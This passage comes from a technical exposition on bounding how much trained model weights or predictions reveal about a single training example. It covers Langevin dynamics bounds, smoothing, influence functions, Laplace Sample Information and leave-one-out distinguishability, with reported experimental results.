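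½ ln(1 + r) + r/(2(n − 1)(1 + r)).

At s = 0.001, this bound is 2.313 nats, while the true value is 2.308 and the leave-one-out KL is 50.5. The bound requires an estimate of v, which may be computed from the other 99 examples. A rough estimate is enough, since an error of a factor of two in either direction adds at most 0.15 nats. This is harder for a neural network, because the reference has to be wider in the directions in which an example moves the weights, and those directions must be found first.

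Averaging the distributions from several dummies can tighten the bound far more than convexity alone guarantees. With K dummies, the density of the equal mixture is everywhere at least 1/K times that of each component, so

KL(Q_S || mixture) ≤ ln K + the smallest of the K separate divergences.

For the noisy average at s = 0.001, using 31 dummies spaced evenly from three standard deviations below the population mean to three above lowers the bound to at most 3.7 nats. In the language-model experiment, two dummies make the bound exact, because the equal mixture of the 2031 and 2041 versions is the resampled mixture itself. The bound is then the true 0.693 nats, while the mean replace-one KL is 16 nats.

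The ln K term lets us use the best dummy for each example. If we picked that dummy after looking at Z_i and left out the ln K, the bound would no longer be valid. We can compare whole averages without adding ln K, because if several references each give a valid bound on the average, the smallest of those bounds is also valid.

Each additional dummy requires at least one more training run for every example under study. Using fifty dummies for each of 1,000 examples would take 50,000 runs even with a single seed, compared with 1,000 for leaving each example out once. A few well-chosen dummies may be a reasonable compromise, especially when an example has only a few plausible values, as when its label is uncertain.

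### Signs that a computed value is loose

- The average exceeds the entropy of one example. For an example with K possible values, anything above ln K is certainly too high.
- Removing an example moves the weights by several standard deviations of the noise along one or a few directions.
- The weights move in much the same direction whichever example is missing, as with the heights, so the divergence mostly reflects the smaller dataset.
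- A few outliers supply most of the average, which suggests heavy tails.
- Another valid reference distribution gives a much smaller average. The original bound is then too high by at least the difference.

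## Computing the bound for training with added noise

When a training procedure adds Gaussian noise at every step, the leave-one-out KL has an upper bound that anyone with the data can compute from ordinary training runs. The standard example is noisy gradient descent, also called Langevin dynamics. It starts from random weights W_0, and each step moves against the mean gradient of the loss and adds fresh noise:

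W_(t+1) = W_t − η × (mean gradient at W_t) + Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β in each coordinate.

Here η is the step size and β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means less noise. When the steps are small and training runs for a long time, the weights approximately follow a Gibbs posterior, a distribution that favours weights with low training loss.

In the previous section, noise was added once, to the final average, and the resulting weights were Gaussian. In noisy gradient descent, the noise from one step changes the gradients in all later steps, and for a neural network there is no known formula for the distribution of the final weights. But given the previous weights, the weights after each step are Gaussian, which is enough to derive a bound.

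### From the last weights to the whole path

The last weights W_T are part of the path W_0, …, W_T, and discarding part of an observation cannot increase a KL divergence. So the KL divergence between a run on S and a run on S_-i is at most as large for the last weights as for the whole path.

The chain rule then splits the path KL into one term per step. Each term is the KL between the two runs' next steps from the same current weights, averaged over the paths of the run on S. The starting weights add nothing, because both runs draw them from the same distribution.

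Given the current weights, both next steps are Gaussian with the same covariance, so their KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. The centres are η‖Δg‖ apart, where

Δg = (gradient of Z_i − mean gradient of the other examples)/n.

Each step therefore adds η²‖Δg‖²/(2 × 2η/β), which simplifies to ηβ‖Δg‖²/4, and

KL(Q_S || Q_-i) ≤ sum over steps of E[ ηβ‖Δg‖²/4 ].

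Averaged over datasets, the right-hand side is also a limit on the unique information.

Pensia, Jog and Loh introduced this step-by-step method in 2018 to bound the information about the whole dataset, using the largest gradient the loss allows. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, replaced that largest gradient with the difference between an example's gradient and the gradients of the rest. Their main derivation gives half the correct KL divergence for each step, although a worked example in their appendix has the right factor.

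Computing the bound doesn't require a training run without Z_i, because every term uses weights from the run on S. It requires only the gradient of Z_i and the mean gradient of the other examples at each step, averaged over a few random seeds. The starting weights, step sizes, noise level and stopping time must not depend on Z_i, which rules out starting from a model pretrained on data that included it. The bound holds even for an observer who sees every intermediate checkpoint as well as the final model.

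Suppose no example's gradient is longer than 1, which a programmer can enforce by scaling down longer ones. Let η = 0.01 and β = n = 10,000. Then ‖Δg‖ is at most 2/10,000, and each step adds at most 25 × 0.00000004 nats, or a millionth of a nat. After 10,000 steps on the full dataset, the total is at most 0.01 nats.

The number of weights affects accuracy, although it does not appear in this calculation. If the loss is half the squared distance between the weights and the example, the noise eventually raises the training loss by about d/(2β) for a model with d weights. With β = 10,000, that is 0.05 for a thousand weights and 50 for a million. In numerical experiments, *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds* (2023) found that noise whose size varies by direction can give better accuracy at the same level of privacy.

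### Mini-batches

Most training computes each gradient on a small random batch of b examples. To compare the two runs, we have both draw the same b examples from the n − 1 examples other than Z_i. With probability b/n, the run on S then replaces a random one of them with Z_i. Every batch from S is equally likely, so the run on S still uses ordinary random batching.

Suppose first that the observer learns all these choices. Extra knowledge can't lower the KL, so the result is a valid upper bound. Steps without a swap are identical in the two runs and add nothing to the KL. In a step with a swap, Δg is the difference between two gradients divided by b. With batches of 100, its length is at most 0.02, and the step adds up to 0.01 nats. About 100 of the 10,000 steps contain a swap, so the total is at most about 1 nat, a hundred times the full-batch figure.

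The factor of 100 is n/b. The example takes part in a fraction b/n of the steps, but when it does, it moves the weights n/b times as far. The KL is proportional to the square of that distance, so the total increases by a factor of (n/b)² × b/n = n/b.

Keeping the batch choices secret recovers most of this loss if there is enough noise. The observer then sees a step whose distribution is a mixture: with probability 1 − b/n it has the same centre as the step without Z_i, and otherwise its centre is slightly shifted. A KL divergence is at most the corresponding chi-squared divergence, which has a simple formula here. With gradients no longer than 1, each step adds at most

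(b/n)² × (e^(2ηβ/b²) − 1).

For 10,000 steps with the same settings as before, the worst-case totals in nats are:

| Batch size | Choices revealed | Choices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 |

The last entry comes from the KL of the mixture itself, because the chi-squared formula is useless there. With batches of 100, a swap shifts the step by at most 0.14 standard deviations of the noise, so an observer can hardly tell whether it happened. The mixture is then close to a Gaussian whose centre has moved by the average shift, which is the full-batch shift. With batches of one, the shift can be 14 standard deviations, which is large enough for an observer to detect the swap from the step.

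Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the same effect, known as privacy amplification by sampling, and their lemma also contains the factor (b/n)². The effect requires random batches. They show that an initial phase of greater leakage is unavoidable when a program cycles through the batches in a fixed order.

### Predicting each step from the other examples

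A better prediction of the next step lowers the bound without changing the training. Above, a randomly chosen example replaced Z_i. Negrea and colleagues instead use the mean gradient of all the other examples. This roughly halves the average squared difference, because the replacement no longer adds randomness of its own. The resulting reference distribution is valid because it depends only on S_-i and the batch choices. However, this method requires computing a gradient over the whole dataset in each step that uses Z_i.

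In their experiments with small networks trained to classify MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs, the summed squared differences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the summed squared gradients used by an earlier bound. Some of this gain must come from steps that don't use the example. On MNIST, with 55,000 examples and batches of 100, only one step in 550 uses it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, credit Negrea and colleagues with seeing that measuring information about part of the data given the rest can help.

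A reference distribution may also use the path so far, because the chain rule compares the next steps given all earlier weights. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, took two candidates for the i-th place and used a coin toss to select one for training. Their reference predicts each step with a weighted average of the two candidates' gradients, where the averaging weights depend on how well each candidate explains the path so far. At first both averaging weights are one half, and every step adds to the KL. Once the path makes clear which candidate was used, the prediction matches the real step and the total KL almost stops growing. With small steps and the correct averaging weights, the total cannot exceed ln 2 nats, the information in the coin toss.

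This reference uses Z_i as one of its candidates, so a bound on unique information cannot use it. It instead gives a bound on the information about which of two known candidates was used for training, as in the framework of Steinke and Zakynthinou.

Haghifam and colleagues used their results to bound the generalisation gap for classifiers trained with full-batch Langevin dynamics. The table gives the figures they reported for the end of training, as percentages of the largest possible loss.

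| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Bound from gradient norms | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Bound of Negrea and colleagues | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| Bound of Haghifam and colleagues | 45 | 17 | 48 | 72 |

A gap can't exceed 100%, so five of these twelve bounds rule nothing out. Reversing the conversion shows that a bound of 4,113% corresponds to an average path KL of more than 3,000 nats for a single image. If the third row uses the formula with the misprint, its figures are too low by a factor of √2.

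The path-based prediction helped most on CIFAR-10, where the network overfitted badly and the two candidates had very different gradients. After about 600 steps, the path left almost no doubt about which candidate was in the training set, and the bound levelled off. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the prediction was only slightly better than chance, and the new bound stayed close to the old one.

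### Why the path bound keeps growing

The path bound adds a term for every step that uses the example, even after more steps stop increasing what the final weights reveal about it. We can see this exactly in a model with a single weight w and loss ½(w − z)², where each example z is a number. Each step moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards the average of the data and adds noise. After many steps, W is that average plus Gaussian noise of variance close to 1/β, as in the noisy average from the previous section.

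Let D be the difference between Z_i and the mean of the other examples. Here Δg always has length |D|/n, so after T steps the path KL is TηβD²/(4n²). Starting from a fixed weight, the last weight is Gaussian in both runs, and its KL is

(βD²/(4n²)) × (2 − η) × (1 − (1 − η)^T)/(1 + (1 − η)^T).

With |D| = 2 and η, β and n as before, the values in nats are:

| Steps | Path KL | KL of the last weight |
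|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000092 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000199 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000199 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000199 |

The last weight reveals no more than 199 steps of the path would, however long training lasts, because each step shrinks the effect of earlier steps by 1% and adds fresh noise. The whole path keeps providing more evidence as training continues. Someone who has it can calculate the noise in each step as if Z_i were missing and average the results, and that average becomes more precise with more steps.

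### Bounds that level off

To show that the KL of the last weights levels off, one follows it directly through training. For very small steps, let u be the training time, meaning the step size times the number of steps, and let K be the KL between the weights of the two runs at time u. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, give the inequality

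dK/du ≤ (β/2) E‖Δg‖² − J/(2β),

where Δg is now the difference between the mean gradients of whichever two datasets are being compared. J is the expected squared gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log ratio of the two densities. The first term is the new information from the current gradients, and the second is the loss of old information as noise blurs the two distributions together. The path bound ignores this loss, though it can then use β/4 in place of β/2.

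A log-Sobolev inequality turns the loss into a brake on K. It guarantees that J is at least a constant multiple of K, so the loss grows with K until it balances the gain. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved such an inequality for full-batch training when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upward in every direction with a curvature of at least some λ > 0. They start from a suitably spread Gaussian and take steps that are small relative to the largest curvature. If replacing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most G, then after T steps

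replace-one KL ≤ (βG²/(λn²)) × (1 − e^(−ληT/2)).

They prove this for Rényi divergences, which include KL as a limiting case. The bound holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one example, so by the convexity argument given earlier it also limits the pointwise unique information of every example. They also construct a case in which the true divergence is at least a quarter of their bound.

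With G = 2, λ = 1 and the usual settings, the ceiling is 0.0004 nats, about twice the exact value for the one-weight model. The path bound is lower than the ceiling for the first 318 steps. Which bound is lower depends heavily on λ, which for many models comes mainly from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.04 nats, and the path bound is still lower after 10,000 steps, at 0.01 nats.

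Altschuler and Talwar need only ordinary convexity, and they allow mini-batches. They assume that the loss is smooth, that no gradient is longer than some L, and that the procedure keeps the weights inside a convex set of diameter D by moving them back whenever they leave it. Up to a constant factor, and with enough noise per batch, the divergence is then at most

(ηβL²/n²) × min( T, Dn/(Lη) ).

The proof uses only the last R steps. The two runs' weights are at most D apart when those steps begin, however long the runs have been diverging. With a convex loss and a suitable step size, a gradient step on the same data never moves two sets of weights further apart, so the noise of R steps can gradually hide the distance between them. This distance adds a term of about βD²/(4ηR) nats to the bound, which shrinks as R grows. The difference between the runs' gradients during those R steps adds another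 term, which grows with R. Choosing R to balance the two terms gives a bound that does not depend on the total number of steps.

For full batches, this argument gives a ceiling of 2βLD/n nats. With L = D = 1 and the usual settings, that is 2 nats, which the path bound reaches only after two million steps, so the new bound doesn't help with a run of 10,000 steps. Altschuler and Talwar show that the levelling off is real by constructing a pair of datasets whose divergence matches their formula up to a constant. If the loss is also strongly convex, the growth stops much sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

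Neural networks have non-convex losses. Futami and Fujisawa's bound covers some non-convex losses, including when training uses mini-batches. The loss must be smooth and also dissipative, which means that far from the origin, gradient steps move the weights back towards it. If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian, the curvature is large enough relative to the noise and the step size η is small enough, the generalisation gap is at most of order √(min(ηT, 1)/n).

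| | Losses | Batches | Datasets compared | When the KL bound levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chourasia and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex | Full | Differ in one example | After about 2/(λη) steps |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Smooth, convex, with bounded gradients and weights | Random and hidden | Differ in one example | After about Dn/(Lη) steps |
| Futami and Fujisawa | Smooth, dissipative, possibly non-convex | Random | Drawn independently | After a number of steps proportional to 1/η |

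The last bound is less informative about a single example. Futami and Fujisawa compare two independently drawn datasets, and their KL bound levels off at a constant that does not shrink as n grows. Their generalisation bound depends on n only because they convert the KL bound into a bound on the generalisation gap. Unique information can't exceed the total information about the dataset, so their result also bounds unique information, but this bound doesn't tighten with more examples. Applying the same recursion to datasets that differ in one example would not fix this, because the recursion contains a constant that remains however similar the datasets are.

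The constant in the log-Sobolev inequality is another weakness. A non-convex loss can have several valleys, and one example may determine which valley a run enters. The final weights then depend on that example until the noise pushes them over the ridge into another valley, and the expected wait can grow exponentially with β. Negrea and colleagues suspected that training stops long before the weights have moved freely among the valleys, and they avoided bounds that assume otherwise. For a similar reason, Altschuler and Talwar doubt that their own method extends to non-convex losses, since gradient steps push nearby weights apart near the boundary between two valleys.

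Some researchers now avoid the information term. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call it intractable for practical training methods and describe recent work that assumes a form of stability instead. This assumption can still bound the generalisation gap, but it does not measure in nats what the weights reveal about an example. The path bound can still do this for a neural network trained with added noise, but it grows with every step that uses the example.

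## Computing the bound for ordinary training

Most training doesn't deliberately add noise. With a fixed seed, training on S gives a single set of weights w, and training on S_-i gives w_-i. If these differ at all, the leave-one-out KL is infinite. Choosing batches at random doesn't solve this, because there are finitely many ways to choose them and the weights they can produce from S generally differ from those they can produce from S_-i. Random starting weights can give both distributions a density, but nobody knows how to evaluate these densities for a real network.

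### Smoothing the trained weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues get around this by smoothing: they add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the weights once, after training. Both distributions are then Gaussian, with centres w and w_-i and the same covariance, and the divergence between them is

½ (w − w_-i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w_-i).

If every weight gets independent noise of variance σ², the smoothed KL is ‖w − w_-i‖²/(2σ²). If removing an example moves the weights by a total distance of 0.1, the smoothed KL is 50 nats with σ = 0.01, 0.5 nats with σ = 0.1 and 0.005 nats with σ = 1. Since it is inversely proportional to the noise variance, we can make it as small as we like by increasing σ, without changing the training.

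The resulting bound limits what the noised weights reveal. The original weights w may reveal more, because adding noise can only remove information. Computing the bound therefore does not protect someone who publishes w from the reconstruction attacks described at the start. Publishing the noised weights would make the bound apply, but in a network with a million weights, noise of σ = 0.1 moves them by a total distance of about 100, a thousand times as far as the example did. If no noise is actually added, the number of nats means little by itself, but it can still be useful for comparing examples.

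The formula applies to a fixed seed. If the seed is random and secret, each smoothed distribution is a mixture over seeds. We can train each pair of models with a shared seed and average the formula's value over seeds. This average is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two mixtures, because KL divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions.

### Choosing the noise

Adding equal noise to every weight is simple, but the resulting bound depends on how the network represents its function. For a hidden unit with ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But the same proportional change in the incoming weights now contributes a hundred times as much to the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change.

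Setting the noise covariance to Σ = σ²F⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix, avoids this problem. Here F is the average over inputs of ∇f ∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. F measures how strongly predictions respond to a small weight change in each direction, so the noise is larger in directions that affect predictions less. The score therefore ignores weight changes that affect no prediction, even though someone reading the weights could see them. The formula also requires the same noise in both runs, so a strict bound needs an F that does not depend on Z_i, such as one computed at the starting weights from public inputs.

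A third choice tries to use the randomness that training already has. Near a minimum, the random choice of batches keeps pushing the weights around while the curvature of the loss pulls them back. In a continuous-time approximation, the weights settle into a Gaussian around the minimum, and its covariance solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/b) Λ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the mean loss, Λ is the covariance of the per-example gradients, η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out KL of this process equals the smoothed KL of the exact minimum, with this Σ as the noise. In the one-weight model of the previous section, with η = 0.01, b = 100 and n = 10,000, an example two standard deviations from the mean of the others gets 0.0004 nats. Their own formula combines a summed loss with the noise of a mean gradient, so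 anyone who wants a value in nats has to fix the scaling first.

The proof assumes squared-error loss with weight decay, a network that is linear in its weights, and training that has reached the steady state. It also assumes that Λ is nearly constant around the minimum and that removing an example leaves Σ unchanged. This last assumption is a serious problem for large networks. The paper's appendix notes that Λ does not have full rank when the weights outnumber the training outputs. Batch noise then moves the weights only along combinations of the training examples' gradients. Removing an example usually removes one of these directions, so training without the example cannot reach the weights that training with it reaches, and the true KL is infinite again.

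### Smoothing the predictions

Many users see only a model's predictions. For them, Harutyunyan and colleagues add noise of variance σ² to the prediction on a random test input x, which gives

(1/(2σ²)) × average over x of ‖f_w(x) − f_{w_-i}(x)‖².

This score is zero if the example changes the weights but no predictions. For small changes it approximately equals the weight score with Σ = σ²F⁻¹, and the two are exactly equal if the network is linear in its weights. It is much easier to compute because it doesn't require inverting a matrix with a row for every weight. The experiments below use this version with σ = 1, so their scores are on an arbitrary scale.

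The prediction score limits what one noisy answer reveals. If an observer collects m answers, each with fresh noise, the divergences add, so the total can be m times as large. Averaging over test inputs also hides the queries that reveal the most. An example may barely affect typical predictions but strongly affect the prediction on its own input, which is the one an attacker would request.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

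Smoothing adds noise to the final weights, but an analyst can also imagine adding noise at every training step. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) leaves the real training unchanged and defines a virtual path that copies each real step and adds fresh Gaussian noise. Since its gradients come from the real path, the virtual path ends at the real final weights plus the accumulated noise. If the noise levels are fixed in advance, this is the same as smoothing the final weights. The virtual path lets the analyst bound the information step by step without retraining.

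Earlier work fixed the noise in advance. Partohaghighi lets the noise covariance depend on earlier steps, for instance on running averages of past gradients. Those averages depend on the data, so the reference distribution cannot simply use the same covariance, and the bound includes an extra KL term for the mismatch between the noise covariance and the reference covariance.

Bounding the generalisation gap requires a further penalty for how much the noise changes the loss. This penalty makes the generalisation bound apply to the real weights. It does not make a leakage bound apply to them, because two sets of weights can have almost the same loss while one reveals far more about an example.

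### Estimating the change without retraining

Smoothing still requires w_-i. By the count in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), measuring the effect of every example by leaving it out takes n + 1 training runs, or 50,001 for a dataset of 50,000 images. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid all of them by replacing the network with a linear approximation:

1. Start from the initial weights w_0 and approximate each prediction by f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)ᵀ(w − w_0). This is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input.
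2. Compute the matrix Θ of dot products between the output gradients of all pairs of training examples. Using 2,000 randomly chosen weights from each layer was accurate enough.
3. Write down the weights after training for time t. For squared error, weight decay λ towards w_0 and very small steps, they are w_t = w_0 + ∇f_0(X) (Θ + λI)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηt(Θ + λI))) (Y − f_0(X)), where X and Y are the training inputs and labels.
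4. Delete the rows and columns of example i from Θ and evaluate the formula again. Updating the old inverse takes time proportional to n², whereas a new inverse would take n³.
5. Subtract the two results to get the change in the weights, or in the predictions on a validation set.

The method needs no training, and the same formula covers training that stops early. But repeating the update for all n examples takes time proportional to n³. The matrix Θ also takes a lot of memory. With 50,000 examples and ten outputs each, it has 500,000 rows and columns, which take up a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

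For a linearised network with one output and weight decay, trained to its minimum, the change has a revealing form:

w − w_-i = H⁻¹ g_i × (y_i − f_-i(x_i)).

Here g_i is the output gradient for example i, H is now the Hessian of the total loss, and f_-i(x_i) is the prediction of the model trained without the example. An example therefore moves the weights a lot if the model trained without it predicts its label badly and the other examples only weakly constrain the weights in the direction of g_i. Mislabelled and unusual examples tend to meet at least one of these conditions.

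Influence functions, an older shortcut, estimate how the minimum would move if the example counted slightly less in the loss, then extrapolate to removing it. In the linear case this gives the same formula, but with f(x_i), the prediction of the model trained on all the data, in place of f_-i(x_i). The resulting estimate is 1 − h_i times the true change, where h_i = g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i measures how much the example determines its own prediction. If the model fits an example almost perfectly only because it was in the training set, the estimate is close to zero while the true change is large.

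The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove under other assumptions that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss is not convex. They also ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models, which is the change that the leave-one-out KL measures. In a small regression, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but greatly increased how much the prediction varied between training runs. A score from a single seed could miss this.

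### Testing the shortcuts against retraining

Harutyunyan and colleagues checked both shortcuts by retraining without each example in turn. They used 1,000 examples for each of two tasks, telling handwritten fours from nines (MNIST) and telling cats from dogs. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true squared changes for training without weight decay.

| | Wide network, from scratch | Small convolutional network, from scratch | Same, pretrained | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-50, pretrained |
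|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, linearised | 0.987 | 0.193 | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.968 |
| Weights, influence functions | 0.935 | 0.319 | 0.736 | 0.675 | 0.897 |
| Predictions, linearised | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.895 |
| Predictions, influence functions | 0.920 | 0.647 | 0.770 | 0.530 | 0.715 |

The first three columns are for MNIST and the last two are for cats and dogs. Linearisation works well if the weights stay close to their initial values, as they do in very wide or pretrained networks. It fails for the small convolutional network trained from scratch, which has to learn its features. For that network, the estimated effects on predictions are almost unrelated to the true ones.

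Strong weight decay (λ = 1,000) removed much of the difference between the methods. Influence functions were then at least slightly better at estimating weight changes in four of the five settings, perhaps because weight decay makes h_i small. For ResNet-50's predictions, both correlations fell to about 0.5. Linearisation was around 30 times faster.

A high correlation shows that a method gets the relative sizes of the effects about right, but the values in nats could still be wrong, since multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

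### From posterior variance to Laplace Sample Information

For one kind of random training, the leave-one-out KL can be estimated from models that all saw the example. Suppose the weights come from a Gibbs posterior whose density is proportional to e^(−total loss), times a factor that does not depend on the data. Leaving out example i multiplies the density by e^(ℓ_i(w)), where ℓ_i is the example's loss, and then rescales it. Therefore

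KL(Q_S || Q_-i) = ln E[e^(ℓ_i)] − E[ℓ_i] ≈ ½ Var(ℓ_i),

where the expectations and the variance are over draws from Q_S. The approximation is good when the loss varies little between draws. In the one-weight model with n = 10,000 and an example at a distance of 2 from the mean of the others, it gives 0.0002 nats, which agrees with the exact value for noisy training in the previous section.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) measures the influence of one example on another by the negative covariance of their losses over sampled weights, and does so for individual tokens in language models. When the two examples are the same, the covariance is the variance in the formula above. This looks like a promising way to estimate the KL for large models, as long as the sampler explores the posterior well.

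Kaiser and colleagues approximate the posterior by a Gaussian instead. Their Laplace approximation puts the centre at the trained weights and uses the inverse Hessian of the total loss as the covariance. They do this for the model trained with the example and again for the one trained without it. Laplace Sample Information is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians:

½ [ tr(Σ_-i⁻¹ Σ) − d + (w_-i − w)ᵀ Σ_-i⁻¹ (w_-i − w) + ln(det Σ_-i / det Σ) ],

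for a model with d weights. Unlike the smoothed KL, it takes into account that removing an example also changes the spread.

This method still needs retraining, so only a small probe is retrained. The probe is a network with one hidden layer that takes image features from a pretrained ResNet-18 as input. For CIFAR-10, scoring all 50,000 images took about 18 hours on one H100 GPU machine, or 1.3 seconds per image. Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian saved memory, and the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking from the full matrix. On 400 images, the probe's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from retraining a whole convolutional network.

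Nobody draws the released weights from this posterior, so the score, like the smoothed KL, does not limit leakage. This is clear from one of their own experiments, which used clipped gradients and added noise to hide individual examples, as in differentially private training. Clipping lowered the scores, but adding more noise had no visible effect on them. The true leave-one-out KL depends on that noise, but the Laplace score ignores it because its spread comes from the curvature of the loss.

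The choice of approximation also affects how examples rank. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from three classes, Laplace Sample Information correlated only weakly with smooth unique information, although both start from the same leave-one-out KL. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the linearisation. The different noise covariances may also explain part of it.

### Leave-one-out distinguishability

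*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) models a network's predictions as a Gaussian process, so the predictions on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Very wide networks with random weights behave this way, and the architecture determines the covariances. Given the training labels, and assuming they contain noise of variance σ², we can calculate the mean and variance of each new prediction exactly. The leave-one-out distinguishability of an example is the KL divergence between the distributions of predictions calculated with and without it.

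If the prediction at an example's own input has variance V without that example, adding it reduces the variance to Vσ²/(V + σ²), whatever the label is. So the KL is positive even when the mean prediction without the example equals its label. In that case, with V = σ², KL(Q_S || Q_-i) is 0.097 nats, whereas smoothing with fixed noise would give zero. Ye and colleagues use the opposite direction, KL(Q_-i || Q_S), which gives 0.153 nats. For a single prediction, this direction is never smaller, because extra data cannot increase the variance in this model.

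They compared the measure with attacks that guess whether a given record was in the training set. For 200 records and training sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the KL tracked the attacks' success much better than the difference between mean predictions did. They also checked the Gaussian process against real networks for 90 records, and the attacks had similar success on both. Training the networks took 100 GPU hours, while the Gaussian process calculation took 40 GPU minutes.

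The same model can show which predictions leak most. In most experiments, the most revealing query was the left-out example itself or a very similar input. Under the Gaussian process, further queries revealed almost nothing more. A score averaged over random test inputs can therefore greatly understate what an attacker learns from one well-chosen query.

Ye and colleagues also found that networks with the smooth GELU activation leak more than those with ReLU, and that the difference grows with depth. One sentence in the paper reverses the two names, but GELU leaks more in both the proof and the tests on trained networks. The tested networks were fully connected and only had to distinguish cars from planes. A Gaussian process with fixed covariances does not learn features, so its results may be less reliable for networks that do. The computed value also depends on the assumed label noise variance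 σ², and grows without limit as σ² approaches zero.

### What the scores find

Most experiments use the scores to examine datasets. Harutyunyan and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random in three image datasets of 1,000 examples each. In all three, the mislabelled images had higher scores on average than the correctly labelled ones, though the two groups' scores overlapped. Kaiser and colleagues also changed 10% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of children's chest X-rays, and some mislabelled images scored higher than every correctly labelled one. Mistakes by human labellers raised the scores less than random changes did, probably because people confuse similar classes. One of the X-rays with high scores was of an adult woman and did not belong in the collection.

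High scores also identify rare groups. In a dataset of 4,000 deer and 4,200 pets, the pets were 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats. The labels did not separate cats from dogs, but the cats tended to have higher scores.

To test pruning, Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring examples from the MNIST task and trained on the rest. Removing many of them hardly affected accuracy, especially when the scores were recomputed after each 5%. Beyond 80%, however, removing the lowest-scoring examples hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring ones, because the few that remained were difficult examples and outliers. Kaiser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split each class of CIFAR-10 into thirds by score and trained a ResNet-9 on each third. The middle third gave the best test accuracy, the lowest third was slightly worse, and the highest third was the worst.

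The scores depend heavily on the details of training. On the cats and dogs task, the scores from two pretrained architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, had a correlation of about 45%. With a single architecture, ResNet-18, changing only the random initial weights of the final layer gave a correlation of about 36%, so one set of scores explains only 13% of the variation in the other. Harutyunyan and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the scores reflect something about the examples themselves. This seems right, but a score from one seed is too noisy to be very informative about a particular person's record.

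Averaging over seeds would reduce the disagreement between them. If that disagreement behaves like independent measurement error, two averages over ten seeds each would have a correlation of about 0.85. The average also bounds the KL when the seed is secret.

### Language models

Retraining a large language model once per document is infeasible, so recent work either removes many documents at once or relies on influence functions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) takes the former approach with OLMo 2, an open language model. It matched previously unseen documents in pairs and added one from each pair, chosen by coin toss, to the training data. A twin model trained on the same data, but with the original text in place of the added documents. For each added document, the study measured how much more likely the document was under the first model than under the twin, then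 subtracted the same figure for its unused partner.

The subtraction matters because adding thousands of documents also makes similar documents more likely, including ones that the model never saw. A raw difference between two models mixes the effect of one document with the effect of its subject area. The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs, each with a document that the model saw once. This design needs very few training runs, but it measures an average effect and gives much less information about any single document. It also measures a change in likelihood, while the leave-one-out KL compares distributions of weights.

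Influence functions give a figure for each document, but the meaning of that figure is less clear. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence in language models as the response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, and does not claim that it predicts the result of retraining without the sentence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled subsets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, high-influence examples were relevant to the behaviour under study, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

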